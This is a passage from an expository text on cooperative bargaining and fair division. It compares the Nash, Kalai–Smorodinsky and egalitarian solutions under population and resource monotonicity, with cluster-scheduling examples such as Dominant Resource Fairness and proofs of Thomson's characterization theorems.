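Prices give another way to see this. Suppose each party has the same budget to spend on the resources, at prices that make demand equal supply. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, recall a result from more than 50 years earlier that this equilibrium maximizes the product of utilities under two conditions. Preferences must be homothetic, meaning that a party with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything, and utilities must double when quantities double, as they do here.

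Each party has a budget of 1. With only the incumbents, memory is plentiful and costs nothing, while processors cost 2 per unit. Each incumbent spends its whole budget on processors and gets half of them. After party 3 arrives, processors and memory each cost 1.5 per unit. Party 2 must now pay 3 for a unit of both, so it can afford only a third of each. It spends half its budget on memory and so less on processors, which lowers their price. Party 1's budget now buys 2/3 of the processors, up from half.

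The version with k newcomers fits this interpretation if each newcomer needs a different resource, such as disk space or network bandwidth, and party 2 needs all of these resources. Party 2 then has to spread its budget over k + 1 resources.

### One divisible good

This cannot happen when there is only one good, because a newcomer can only make it scarcer. Suppose the parties divide a fixed amount of the good, and party i gets utility uᵢ(z) from an amount z. Each utility function is smooth, starts at zero, is strictly increasing, and is concave, meaning each additional unit adds no more utility than the one before.

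Maximizing the product of the utilities is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms. A little more of the good raises the logarithm of party i's utility at the rate

uᵢ′(z) / uᵢ(z),

which is the party's marginal log-utility. As z grows, the denominator rises and the numerator does not, so the rate falls. Everyone receives some of the good under the Nash solution, since otherwise the product would be zero. Everyone also has the same marginal log-utility. If two parties' rates differed, moving a little of the good to the party with the higher rate would raise the sum.

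When a newcomer arrives and receives some of the good, the incumbents together have less than before. At least one of them therefore has less, and that incumbent's marginal log-utility has risen. Since all marginal log-utilities are equal again at the new outcome, every incumbent's must have risen, so every incumbent has less of the good than before.

For example, suppose 15 units are divided between two parties, and z units give party 1 utility z and party 2 utility √z. Their marginal log-utilities are 1/z and 1/(2z), so party 1 gets twice as much as party 2 and the division is (10, 5). If party 3 joins with the same utility function as party 1, the division becomes (6, 3, 6). A party that can use only a limited amount may lose nothing, as in the earlier division of three units, but no incumbent can gain.

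The proof fails with two goods because each good has its own rate, and an arrival can raise one rate and lower the other. In the cluster, the rate for memory rose and the rate for processors fell. In *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, Youngsub Chun and William Thomson (1988) showed that violations can occur with any number of goods greater than one. They also showed that, with two parties, both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy resource monotonicity when there is one good but can violate it when there are several.

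### Additive utilities

The Nash solution does not always violate the axiom when there are several goods. Suppose party 2 can use processors and memory interchangeably, so its utility is the sum of the amounts it receives. With only the two incumbents, the Nash solution gives all the processors to party 1 and all the memory to party 2, for utilities of (1, 1). When party 3 arrives and competes for memory, party 2 gives up two thirds of the memory and takes a third of the processors in compensation. All three utilities are then 2/3, so party 1 loses along with party 2.

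After the arrival, the parties hold the same resources as when party 2 needed both together. Party 1 has two thirds of the processors, party 3 has two thirds of the memory, and party 2 has a third of each. But before the arrival, party 2 had half of the processors when it needed both resources together and none when it could substitute one for the other. Its share of the processors therefore fell in the first case and rose in the second.

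Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, prove that the Nash solution is population monotonic in every cake-cutting problem with additive utilities. A cake is a divisible resource, such as land or time, whose parts may be worth different amounts to different parties. Utilities are additive when a party's utility from several pieces is the sum of their values to that party.

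In their proof, they examine what happens when slices move back from incumbents who gained to incumbents who lost. A short argument also works for the Nash solution, which gives each slice to the party for whom its value is the largest fraction of total utility. Suppose an arrival makes some incumbents better off, and consider those whose utility has risen by the largest percentage. The value of every slice is now a smaller fraction of their total utility, and this fraction has fallen by a larger percentage than for any incumbent outside this group. They therefore cannot have acquired a slice from an incumbent outside the group.

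Everything these incumbents now hold must already have belonged to members of the group, so they could have rearranged their slices before the newcomer arrived and made themselves all better off without hurting anyone. This contradicts the fact that Nash outcomes are always Pareto-optimal.

The theorem also covers every rule that maximizes the sum of some concave function of the parties' utilities, including the rule that maximizes the plain sum. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai do not know whether concavity is necessary.

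In this setting, the Nash solution is also resource monotonic, and nobody prefers another party's piece to their own, so each of n parties gets a piece worth at least 1/n of the whole cake by its own valuation. Leximin has this guarantee only if it compares the fractions of the cake's value that the parties receive, but then it is not resource monotonic. If it compares utilities directly, it is resource monotonic but lacks the guarantee. So when utilities are additive, population monotonicity is no reason to abandon the Nash solution, and resource monotonicity is a reason to prefer it to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

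Bogomolnaia and Moulin also favour the Nash solution for additive utilities, but their main example shows a drawback. There are n − 1 goods, each wanted by a different single-minded party, and one flexible party that likes all the goods equally. The Nash solution gives each single-minded party (n − 1)/n of its good and the flexible party 1/n of every good. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution splits every good in half between the flexible party and the party that wants only that good.

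With four parties, the Nash solution gives the flexible party a quarter of everything, the same as under an equal split, while the others get three times as much as under an equal split. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept the objection that the flexible party gets no reward for being easy to satisfy, but they consider half of every good too much for one party out of four. Population monotonicity does not settle this disagreement over how to divide the gains from flexibility, because both solutions satisfy the axiom here.

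Additivity is a strong assumption even for land and time, because a builder may need a single connected plot and a department that books a conference room needs an unbroken period. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, study parties that can use only one connected piece. They prove that no Pareto-optimal rule for such parties can be population monotonic and guarantee each of n parties at least 1/n of the cake's value. A counterpart of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the largest possible equal fraction of that value. It is population monotonic and provides the guarantee, but it is only weakly Pareto-optimal.

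### Needs in fixed proportions

Computing jobs often need resources in fixed proportions, as party 2 did in the original example. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule of the same name for dividing a data centre among users with such needs. According to *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* (Stoica and Ghodsi, 2018), this rule is the de facto scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two systems for running jobs on clusters of machines.

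A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need the most of, as a fraction of total supply. The user's dominant share is the fraction of that resource it receives. Dominant Resource Fairness makes the dominant shares equal and as large as possible.

In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so user 1's dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so user 2's dominant resource is processors. Dominant Resource Fairness lets user 1 run three tasks and user 2 run two. User 1 gets 12 of the 18 gigabytes and user 2 gets 6 of the 9 processors, so both dominant shares are 2/3.

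Equalizing users' dominant shares gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Each user could have a dominant share of 1 if alone on the cluster, so equal dominant shares give all users the same fraction of their ideal utility. If the dominant share itself measures utility, the rule is also the egalitarian solution.

Stoica and Ghodsi compare Dominant Resource Fairness with the competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, which maximizes the product of the dominant shares and is therefore the Nash solution. In the same cluster, the equilibrium gives user 1 a dominant share of 91 percent and user 2 one of 55 percent. It uses both resources completely, while Dominant Resource Fairness leaves 4 gigabytes of memory idle.

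Dominant Resource Fairness satisfies population monotonicity when every user needs at least a little of every resource. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula that makes this easy to check. Let dᵢᵣ be the fraction of resource r that user i needs for each unit of its dominant share. The common dominant share is then

x = 1 / (the largest, over all resources r, of the sum of dᵢᵣ over all users i).

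A new user adds to each sum, so x cannot rise. By the same reasoning, x cannot fall when a user leaves. In an earlier report with the same main title, Ghodsi, Zaharia and Hindman (2010) counted it as an advantage that users can give up resources without hurting other users' allocations.

The competitive equilibrium can violate the axiom even when everyone needs every resource. In a variant of the original example, party 1 needs a tenth as much memory as processors, and party 3 needs a tenth as many processors as memory. The equilibrium still gives the two incumbents dominant shares of 1/2 each before party 3 arrives. When party 3 joins, party 1's share rises to about 0.61, party 2's falls to 1/3, and party 3 gets about 0.61. Under Dominant Resource Fairness, both incumbents' shares fall slightly, from 1/2 to about 0.48.

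If some users have no need for a resource, the formula can leave usable resources idle. Parkes and colleagues therefore extend it to allocate in several rounds, so that users who can still benefit keep receiving resources after others have stopped. The extended rule is the leximin version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and it can violate population monotonicity.

For example, suppose two newcomers who need only memory join parties 1 and 2 in the original example. All four dominant shares rise together until the memory runs out, when each share is 1/3. Party 1 needs no memory, so it takes the remaining processors and reaches 2/3, up from 1/2 before the newcomers arrived. If party 1 needed even a tiny amount of memory, it would stop at about 1/3, and a third of the processors would be idle. The original rule therefore guarantees that no existing party gains when newcomers join, though it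 can leave resources idle. Not every scheduler based on the rule keeps this guarantee.

The competitive equilibrium can also reward a user for misstating its needs, whereas Dominant Resource Fairness never does. In the cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes, suppose user 2 falsely claims to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1. Under the competitive equilibrium, its share of the processors rises from 55 to 60 percent, and user 1's dominant share falls from 91 to 80 percent. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accordingly prefer the egalitarian rule when needs are in fixed proportions, although they criticize it when utilities are additive. They know of no normative advantage for the competitive rule in the fixed-proportions case.

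For clusters where jobs arrive and finish at random, Bonald and Roberts (2014) disagree in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*. They use analysis and simulation to argue that proportional fairness, another name for the Nash solution, is preferable there and that protection against misstated needs matters little.

The example with eight newcomers suggests why the Nash solution might perform well. If utility measures how fast a party's work gets done, the ten parties together complete 8.2 units of work under the Nash solution and only 5 under the other two. The Nash solution does this by slowing party 2, whose work occupies nine resources at once. A user whose needs vary from job to job may accept this, because it will sometimes be in party 1's position. A user who always needs every resource has more reason to object, although it may also benefit if other jobs finish sooner and free their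 resources.

Parkes and colleagues found that, with m resources, Dominant Resource Fairness can achieve as little as about 1/m of the maximum total utility. But they also proved that the same is true of any rule that makes each user at least as well off as an equal split would. The competitive equilibrium meets that condition, so its worst case is no better.

### Markets that start from equal division

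The Nash solution's failure is related to an older result about markets. Chichilnisky and Thomson (1987), in *The walrasian mechanism from equal division is not monotonic*, showed that trade from equal shares can violate population monotonicity, as it did in the earlier example of bread and wine. According to Thomson, this can happen even when preferences are homothetic. If utilities also double when quantities double, the market outcome is the Nash outcome, so the Nash solution violates the axiom whenever the market does.

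In the bread and wine market, let each party's utility be the number of complete sets it can consume, such as three loaves and a bottle for party 1. The market outcome then maximizes the product of the utilities both before and after party 3 arrives. Party 1's utility rises from 25 to about 29, and party 2's falls from 25 to about 12.

A similar effect, the transfer paradox, can occur in markets where the number of parties stays the same. One party gives goods to another, and the resulting price changes leave the giver better off and the recipient worse off. When a third party joins the bread and wine market, each incumbent's initial share of the goods falls from a half to a third, as if each had given the newcomer a sixth of the total supply. Party 1 ends up better off despite this loss.

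Thomson reports a 1987 result by Jones for homothetic preferences. If parties do not substitute one good for another when prices change, the market violates population monotonicity exactly when it is subject to the transfer paradox. If they do substitute, the market can violate the axiom even when the paradox is impossible.

The egalitarian-equivalent rule is a counterpart of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in these economies. It gives each party a bundle that the party considers exactly as good as the same fraction of the total supply, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Thomson reports that this rule is population monotonic when every party always wants more of every good. Parkes and colleagues point out that the rule is the same as Dominant Resource Fairness when each party wants goods in fixed proportions.

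In the bread and wine market, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each incumbent a utility of about 14 after party 3 arrives, and party 3 gets about 43 bottles of wine. Neither incumbent gains from the arrival. However, compared with the Nash solution, party 2 is only slightly better off, up from about 12, while party 1 gets less than half of the 29 it would have had. About 43 loaves remain uneaten because no wine is left to go with them.

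## The theorem that singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The Nash solution is Pareto-optimal, anonymous, scale invariant and continuous, and many other rules share these properties. Adding population monotonicity leaves only one rule. Thomson proved the result in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*:

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto-optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity.

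The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies all five axioms, so the proof has to show that no other rule does. The proof places the parties' problem inside a larger, symmetric problem whose outcome the axioms determine, then uses population monotonicity to draw a conclusion about the original problem.

### The domain and the Pareto condition

The theorem concerns rules that apply to groups of every size. Driesen's (2016) *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* describes a standard setting for such rules. Any finite group drawn from an infinite pool of potential parties may face a bargaining problem. The feasible sets meet essentially the conditions set out earlier, and the rule must choose an outcome from each.

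The 1983 paper's abstract lists "Pareto-optimality", but on this domain the condition has to be weak Pareto-optimality. A fully Pareto-optimal rule is also weakly Pareto-optimal, so if it satisfied the other axioms, by the theorem it would have to be the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But that solution is not fully Pareto-optimal in Roth's three-party example, so no rule satisfies the stronger list of axioms. In the book by Thomson and Lensberg (1989), the chapter *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* includes weak Pareto-optimality among the axioms that the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky theorems share.

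### The proof for two parties

Let F be any rule that satisfies the axioms, and let S be any feasible set for parties 1 and 2.

1. Divide each party's utility by its ideal utility, so that both ideals become 1. By scale invariance, the rule's choice from the rescaled set determines its choice from the original. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome in the rescaled set is (x, x) for some x between 1/2 and 1. From here on, S means the rescaled set.

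2. Add party 3 and build a feasible set T for all three. Start with S for parties 1 and 2. Add a copy of S for parties 2 and 3, with party 2 in party 1's role and party 3 in party 2's. Add another copy for parties 3 and 1, with party 3 in party 1's role and party 1 in party 2's. Then add the point (x, x, x), all lotteries over these outcomes, and every outcome that results from lowering someone's utility.

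3. Check that the newcomer leaves the incumbents' opportunities unchanged. When party 3's utility drops to zero, the copy for parties 2 and 3 leaves outcomes in which only party 2 has any utility, and at most 1. The copy for parties 3 and 1 does the same for party 1. The point (x, x, x) becomes (x, x). All these outcomes already belong to S, and so do lotteries over them, because S is convex. The section of T for parties 1 and 2 is therefore exactly S.

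4. Find the rule's choice from T. If party 1 takes party 2's place, party 2 takes party 3's and party 3 takes party 1's, T stays the same. Anonymity then requires equal utilities. No outcome in T gives all three parties more than x, since lowering party 3 to zero would then give a point of S that is better for both incumbents than (x, x). By weak Pareto-optimality, F(T) = (x, x, x).

5. Return to S. Population monotonicity implies that neither incumbent gained when party 3 arrived, so each had at least x in S. With two parties, (x, x) is Pareto-optimal, so no other outcome in S gives both of them at least x. Hence F(S) = (x, x).

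The fourth step needs anonymity because the weaker symmetry axiom applies only if T also stays the same when two parties swap places and the third stays in place. Such a swap generally changes T unless S itself is symmetric.

Continuity isn't needed when there are only two parties. Suppose party 1 could get more than x while party 2 kept x, with x below 1. A lottery with a small chance of party 2's best outcome would then give both parties more than x, which is impossible because (x, x) is weakly Pareto-optimal. So (x, x) is always fully Pareto-optimal.

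Including the point (x, x, x) in T lets the newcomer obtain x while the two incumbents keep x each. Without it, the highest equal outcome in T could be below x, and population monotonicity would then guarantee the incumbents less than x each in S.

### The three-unit problem

In the earlier division of three units, where party 2 can use at most one, the ideal point is (3, 1). Dividing party 1's utility by 3 gives a set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 1) and (0, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (3/4, 3/4). In the larger problem T, any rule that satisfies the axioms gives everyone 3/4. The rule must therefore give each incumbent at least 3/4 before party 3 arrives, and only (3/4, 3/4) does so. In the original units this is (2.25, 0.75).

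With the copies alone, the proof would have shown only that each incumbent gets at least 5/9, because the highest equal outcome that lotteries over the copies can produce is 5/9 for each party.

The Nash solution gives the pair (2/3, 1) in rescaled utilities. In T, it also gives everyone 3/4, because it is anonymous and efficient. When party 3 arrives, party 1's utility therefore rises from 2 to 2.25 in the original units, while party 2's falls from 1 to 0.75.

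The same construction shows that a weakly Pareto-optimal, anonymous and scale invariant rule violates population monotonicity if it differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution on even one two-party problem. One of the two parties must get less than x from S, and that party gains when party 3 joins and everyone gets x.

A supporter of the Nash solution can object, with some merit, that T is contrived, because it cannot arise from dividing a single good. The Nash solution is population monotonic in all such divisions and also satisfies the other four axioms, so the theorem gives someone who will only ever divide one good no reason to abandon the Nash solution. The theorem matters more for a rule that must handle any feasible set that comes up, including those in which parties compete for several resources.

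### What scale invariance contributes

Without the rescaling, the arrival could expand the incumbents' opportunities, and population monotonicity would then not apply. In the three-unit problem, for example, party 2 can get at most 1 in S, but the copy for parties 2 and 3 puts it in party 1's role, where it could get 3. When all ideals equal 1, every party can take every other party's role without exceeding its own ideal utility.

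The axiom therefore makes the choice of units harmless and also lets the proof treat parties with very different prospects as interchangeable, once each party's utility is measured against its own ideal. Someone who thinks a unit of utility means the same for everybody will reject this step, because it treats party 1's ideal of 3 and party 2's ideal of 1 as equal.

Rescaling utilities so that every party's ideal is 1 does not by itself favour equal fractions of the ideal. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) uses the same rescaling to derive the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of the rescaled utilities. In the three-unit problem, this solution selects (2, 1), as the Nash solution does. It also gives everyone 3/4 in T, so party 1 gains from the arrival here too.

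### Larger groups

With three incumbents, the same construction needs more than one newcomer. Suppose parties 1 and 2 divide one unit and party 3 can have a separate unit. In a copy of this problem for parties 4, 1 and 2, parties 4 and 1 divide one unit and party 2 can have the separate unit. If party 4 gets nothing, parties 1 and 2 can each have a full unit. The original problem did not allow this, so adding the newcomer has expanded the incumbents' opportunities.

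The difficulty arises because the copy involves two of the original parties. If it involved only one, lowering everyone else's utility to zero would leave outcomes in which only that party can have positive utility, up to 1, and these are already feasible. The proof therefore needs enough newcomers for each copy to share at most one party with the original group, while the arrangement remains symmetric across all parties.

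A round table with seven seats is enough for three incumbents. They sit in seats 1, 2 and 4, and newcomers take the other four. The original problem is placed on seats 1, 2 and 4, and rotating it one seat at a time gives six copies, on seats 2, 3 and 5, seats 3, 4 and 6, and so on. Any two of the seven groups share at most one seat, because the clockwise distances from one seat in a group to another are all different.

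For n incumbents, a table with 2ⁿ − 1 seats works, with the incumbents in seats 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With two incumbents, this takes one newcomer and gives the earlier construction. Four incumbents take eleven newcomers, and ten take 1,013. Other arrangements use fewer newcomers (nine are enough for four incumbents), but larger groups still need more parties.

The rest of the argument hardly changes. Rescale the incumbents' utilities so that every ideal is 1 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome gives each incumbent x. Add the outcome in which every party, incumbent or new, gets x, and include all lotteries and reductions. The incumbents' section is again S. Cyclically permuting the parties does not change the feasible set, so anonymity and weak Pareto-optimality imply that everyone gets x. By population monotonicity, each incumbent gets at least x in S.

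This settles the case where the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is Pareto-optimal. If it is only weakly Pareto-optimal, some incumbents might get more than x, and ruling this out requires continuity. In the problem where parties 1 and 2 divide one unit and party 3 has a separate unit, the argument so far shows that everyone gets at least 1/2. Parties 1 and 2 therefore get exactly 1/2 each, but party 3 could get anything from 1/2 to 1.

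Now suppose that each unit party 3 receives reduces the total available to the other two by a hundredth of a unit, so that x₁ + x₂ + 0.01x₃ ≤ 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is about 0.4975 for each party. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, since any gain for party 3 now means a loss for party 1 or 2, so the rule must select it. As the reduction shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and continuity requires the rule to select that outcome when there is no reduction. The same method works for every feasible set. One can make each party's gains slightly reduce what all the others can receive, apply the result for Pareto-optimal outcomes, and let the reduction shrink to zero.

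### Why the supply of parties must be unlimited

Larger groups need more newcomers, so no fixed number of potential parties is enough for groups of every size. The axiom restricts what the rule would do if the newcomers arrived, and this is enough to determine what it does for the parties present, even if no newcomers ever arrive.

The theorem can fail if the number of potential parties is finite. If only three parties could ever exist, a rule could use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for pairs and, for all three parties, maximize the product of utilities while giving no party more than it would get in either of its pairs. This rule satisfies all five axioms. But when parties 1 and 2 divide one unit and party 3 has its own unit, it gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) instead of the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Because there is no fourth party to consider, population monotonicity only sets upper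 limits on what each party gets in the three-party outcome.

The theorem is therefore weaker for a permanent committee with a fixed list of possible members. It still determines the solution for every pair if a third member is possible, but for larger groups it relies on hypothetical arrivals that the committee's rules may exclude.

### What happens when an axiom is dropped

For each axiom, some rule other than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the remaining four. Except in the row for continuity, the last column gives that rule's outcome in the three-unit problem, where the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (2.25, 0.75).

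| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Population monotonicity | Nash | (2, 1) |
| Scale invariance | Egalitarian | (1, 1) |
| Weak Pareto-optimality | Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities divided by the number of parties | (1.13, 0.38) |
| Anonymity | Kalai–Smorodinsky with party 1's ideal utility counted twice | (2.57, 0.43) |
| Continuity | Kalai–Smorodinsky, except that groups of three share out some unused utility | (1/2, 1/2, 1) in the problem with a separate unit |

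Dividing the Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities by the number of parties increases everyone's losses from an arrival, which population monotonicity allows. Driesen uses a similar rule as a counterexample to a different claim. It selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome for one or two parties and half of it for larger groups. If two parties share a unit and a third joins with its own unit, each of the three ends with 1/4, even though the newcomer doesn't compete with the others. Weak Pareto-optimality rules out such waste.

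Weighted versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution give some parties a larger fraction of their ideal utilities than others. They are population monotonic for the same reason as the original. Driesen omits anonymity because he treats a bargaining problem as the summary of an actual negotiation, whose procedure can favour one side. An arbitrator has less reason to omit it, unless some parties have stronger claims.

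The rule in the last row differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only for groups of three. It uses leximin on the fractions of ideal utility to raise parties' utilities above the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome without lowering anyone else's, but gives no party more than it would get in either of its pairs. This limit ensures that nobody gains when a third party joins a pair. When a fourth joins, the rule returns to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which nobody gets more than before. Continuity therefore keeps party 3 at 1/2 in the problem with a separate unit, since population monotonicity would have allowed it the whole unit.

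### The 1975 theorem

Kalai and Smorodinsky reached the same solution for two parties without changing the size of the group. Rachmilevitch points out in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that their theorem shares weak Pareto-optimality, symmetry and scale invariance with Nash's and differs only in using individual monotonicity.

Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, gives a short proof of the 1975 result that also uses a symmetric problem, but a smaller one. We can rescale S so that both ideals are 1 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (x, x). S then contains the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (x, x) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so the rule selects (x, x) from it. Enlarging the set to S leaves both ideals at 1, so by individual monotonicity both parties still get at least x. Only (x, x) allows this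 in S.

Thomson's proof uses a larger group where the 1975 proof uses a smaller feasible set, and both end with the same lower bound of x for each party. But the axioms appeal to different intuitions. Individual monotonicity concerns parties whose opportunities improve, while population monotonicity concerns parties who must make room for another claimant. Someone could reasonably doubt that everyone should benefit when opportunities improve and still accept that no incumbent should profit from a newcomer's claim.

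With three or more parties, the last step of the 1975 proof fails because several outcomes may give everyone at least x. Replacing full Pareto-optimality with the weak condition and adding continuity repairs the proof, as in Thomson's. Both approaches can therefore handle larger groups. The advantage of population monotonicity is that it supports the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with an argument that does not depend on how a fixed group should respond to new opportunities.

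### Consistency in place of population monotonicity

With different axioms, allowing for a third party can single out the Nash solution instead. A theorem that Vartiainen credits to Lensberg does this by keeping anonymity, scale invariance and continuity, requiring full Pareto-optimality, and replacing population monotonicity with consistency for pairs.

In his sketch of the proof, he scales the two-party problem S so that the Nash outcome is (1/2, 1/2), which means S lies inside the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. He then adds a third party who competes with neither incumbent, so the constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 1. Pareto-optimality and anonymity give the outcome (1/2, 1/2, 1).

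The next step is to trim this feasible set slightly, so that when party 3 gets its full unit, the payoffs available to parties 1 and 2 are those in S. By continuity, the outcome stays close to (1/2, 1/2, 1). If the edge of S follows the edge of the triangle for a short distance around (1/2, 1/2), every efficient outcome nearby gives party 3 exactly 1. Party 3 can then leave with its unit, and consistency requires the other two to keep what they have. Since the trimming can be arbitrarily slight, their outcome in S must be (1/2, 1/2). By continuity, the result also holds for sets whose edge has no such straight stretch.

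The two theorems thus differ mainly in whether a departing party takes its share with it. No rule that is weakly Pareto-optimal, anonymous, scale invariant and continuous can be both population monotonic and consistent, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only such rule that is population monotonic, and it is not consistent.

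## The theorem that singles out the egalitarian solution

The Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem has no force for someone who rejects scale invariance. In *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution*, Thomson replaced that axiom with independence of irrelevant alternatives and arrived at a different rule:

The egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto-optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives, continuity and population monotonicity.

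*Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* gives the usual argument for independence, which is that an outcome that was the best of many should look at least as good when there are fewer alternatives. Social choice theorists call the axiom Property α or the Chernoff condition. Kenneth Arrow used the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition in his work on voting.

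### The proof

Let F be any rule that satisfies the five axioms, and let S be any feasible set. An example is the problem x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, where the egalitarian outcome is (1, 1).

1. Choose a unit of utility so that the egalitarian outcome of S gives every party 1. All parties switch to the same new unit, so this step does not compare or rescale them separately and does not need scale invariance. In the example, the units are already right.

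2. Add newcomers until the group has q members, where q is at least the largest total utility in S. Let the larger group face the set of all utility lists that add up to at most q. This set contains S, with zeros for the newcomers. It is symmetric, so symmetry and weak Pareto-optimality give everyone 1. In the example, the largest total is 3, at the outcome (3, 0), so one newcomer is enough and F selects (1, 1, 1).

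3. Shrink this set to a smaller one, T, which contains only S, the outcome that gives everyone 1, all lotteries over these, and every outcome that results from lowering someone's utility. F's choice is still available, so by independence F also gives everyone 1 in T.

4. Check that the incumbents' opportunities are unchanged. With the newcomers at zero, the added outcome gives each incumbent 1, which is the egalitarian outcome of S. Lotteries between it and other points of S are in S too, because S is convex. The section of T for the incumbents is therefore S.

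5. Apply population monotonicity. No incumbent gained when the newcomers arrived, so F gives each incumbent at least 1 in S. If the egalitarian outcome is Pareto-optimal, as it is in the example, no other outcome does this, and F must select it.

Symmetry is enough here because the set in the second step stays the same under any permutation of the parties, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof needed anonymity.

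As in the earlier proof, the argument uses continuity for the cases where the egalitarian outcome is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Here these cases include two-party problems. In the three-unit problem, the steps so far establish that party 2 gets exactly 1 and party 1 gets from 1 to 2, and continuity narrows this to (1, 1).

The number of newcomers the proof requires depends on how far the largest total exceeds what the parties can achieve with equal utilities. If two parties divide 1,000 units and party 2 can use only one, the proof requires 998 newcomers, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof requires only one for any pair. The argument would therefore not cover some two-party problems if the pool of potential parties were fixed.

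*Problems of Fair Division and the Egalitarian Solution: A Reconsideration* (Lahiri, 1999) gives simpler proofs of two theorems that characterize the egalitarian solution when the number of parties can vary.

### Why the Nash solution cannot comply

Either of Thomson's theorems implies that the Nash solution violates population monotonicity, because it satisfies all the other axioms but differs from the rules the theorems single out. The earlier example with two resources showed one violation, and the construction above produces another.

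In the example, T contains the nonnegative utilities with x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + 2x₃ ≤ 3, 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3 and x₃ ≤ 1. The Nash solution gives the incumbents (1.5, 0.75) on their own and gives all three parties (1, 1, 1) after party 3 joins. Party 2 gains 0.25, even though the arrival adds nothing to what the incumbents can achieve. The same happens under any weakly Pareto-optimal and symmetric rule that satisfies independence, whenever it gives some party less than the egalitarian solution does.

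The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the incumbents (1.5, 0.75), but it avoids the violation because it does not satisfy independence. In the set of utilities that add up to at most 3, every party's ideal is 3, so it selects (1, 1, 1). In T the ideals are 3, 1.5 and 1, so it selects (1.5, 0.75, 0.5) even though (1, 1, 1) is still available.

Thus no weakly Pareto-optimal, anonymous and continuous rule satisfies scale invariance, independence and population monotonicity together. For each pair of these three axioms, exactly one such rule satisfies both.

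| Axioms kept | Axiom given up | The only rule left |
|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance and independence | Population monotonicity | Nash |
| Scale invariance and population monotonicity | Independence | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| Independence and population monotonicity | Scale invariance | Egalitarian |

### Without efficiency or symmetry

*Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path solutions* (1989), a chapter of the book by Thomson and Lensberg, raises the question of how much freedom one would gain by dropping each axiom in turn. Dropping the Pareto condition adds very little. Thomson (1984), in *Truncated Egalitarian solutions*, showed that for three or more parties the other four axioms allow only rules that give everyone the egalitarian utility or some cap, whichever is lower.

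For example, a rule might cap each party's utility at 12 divided by the number of parties. Two parties dividing 10 units then get 5 each, but two dividing 100 units get 6 each and waste the other 88. The cap can fall but not rise as the group grows. If the cap were 4 for pairs and 6 for groups of three, two parties with 100 units would each gain 2 when a third joined with its own separate supply.

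In the theorem, the Pareto condition only removes the cap, so the equality is not a side effect of requiring efficiency.

Groups of two are an exception because the only smaller groups that could constrain them are single parties. A rule could give a single party everything, use the Nash solution for pairs, and give everyone zero in larger groups, and nobody would gain from an arrival.

Using the Nash solution for groups of three and zero for larger groups would not work. Suppose two parties divide one unit, and a third party joins and competes only with party 2. As in the earlier example, party 1 then gets 2/3, so it must have had at least 2/3 before. If the newcomer competes only with party 1 instead, the same reasoning shows that party 2 must have had at least 2/3 before, but two parties dividing one unit cannot both have that much.

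Thomson (1983), in *Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path Solutions*, found that without symmetry, the remaining axioms essentially lead to the wider class of monotone path solutions, again with an exception for pairs. Such a solution fixes a path for each group in advance and selects the highest feasible point on it. The path starts at zero, and nobody's utility falls along it. The egalitarian path raises everyone's utility equally. Another path might do so until everyone has 10, then give party 1 two units for each unit that each other party gets.

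A larger group's path must take the incumbents through the same combinations of utilities as their own path does. The earlier rule that gave pairs equal utilities but gave party 1 a double share in groups of three broke this condition, so party 1 gained when a third party arrived.

The theorem also needs continuity, because a rule that uses leximin for pairs and the egalitarian solution for all larger groups satisfies the other four axioms. In the three-unit problem, this rule gives (2, 1).

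### Weak stability in place of independence

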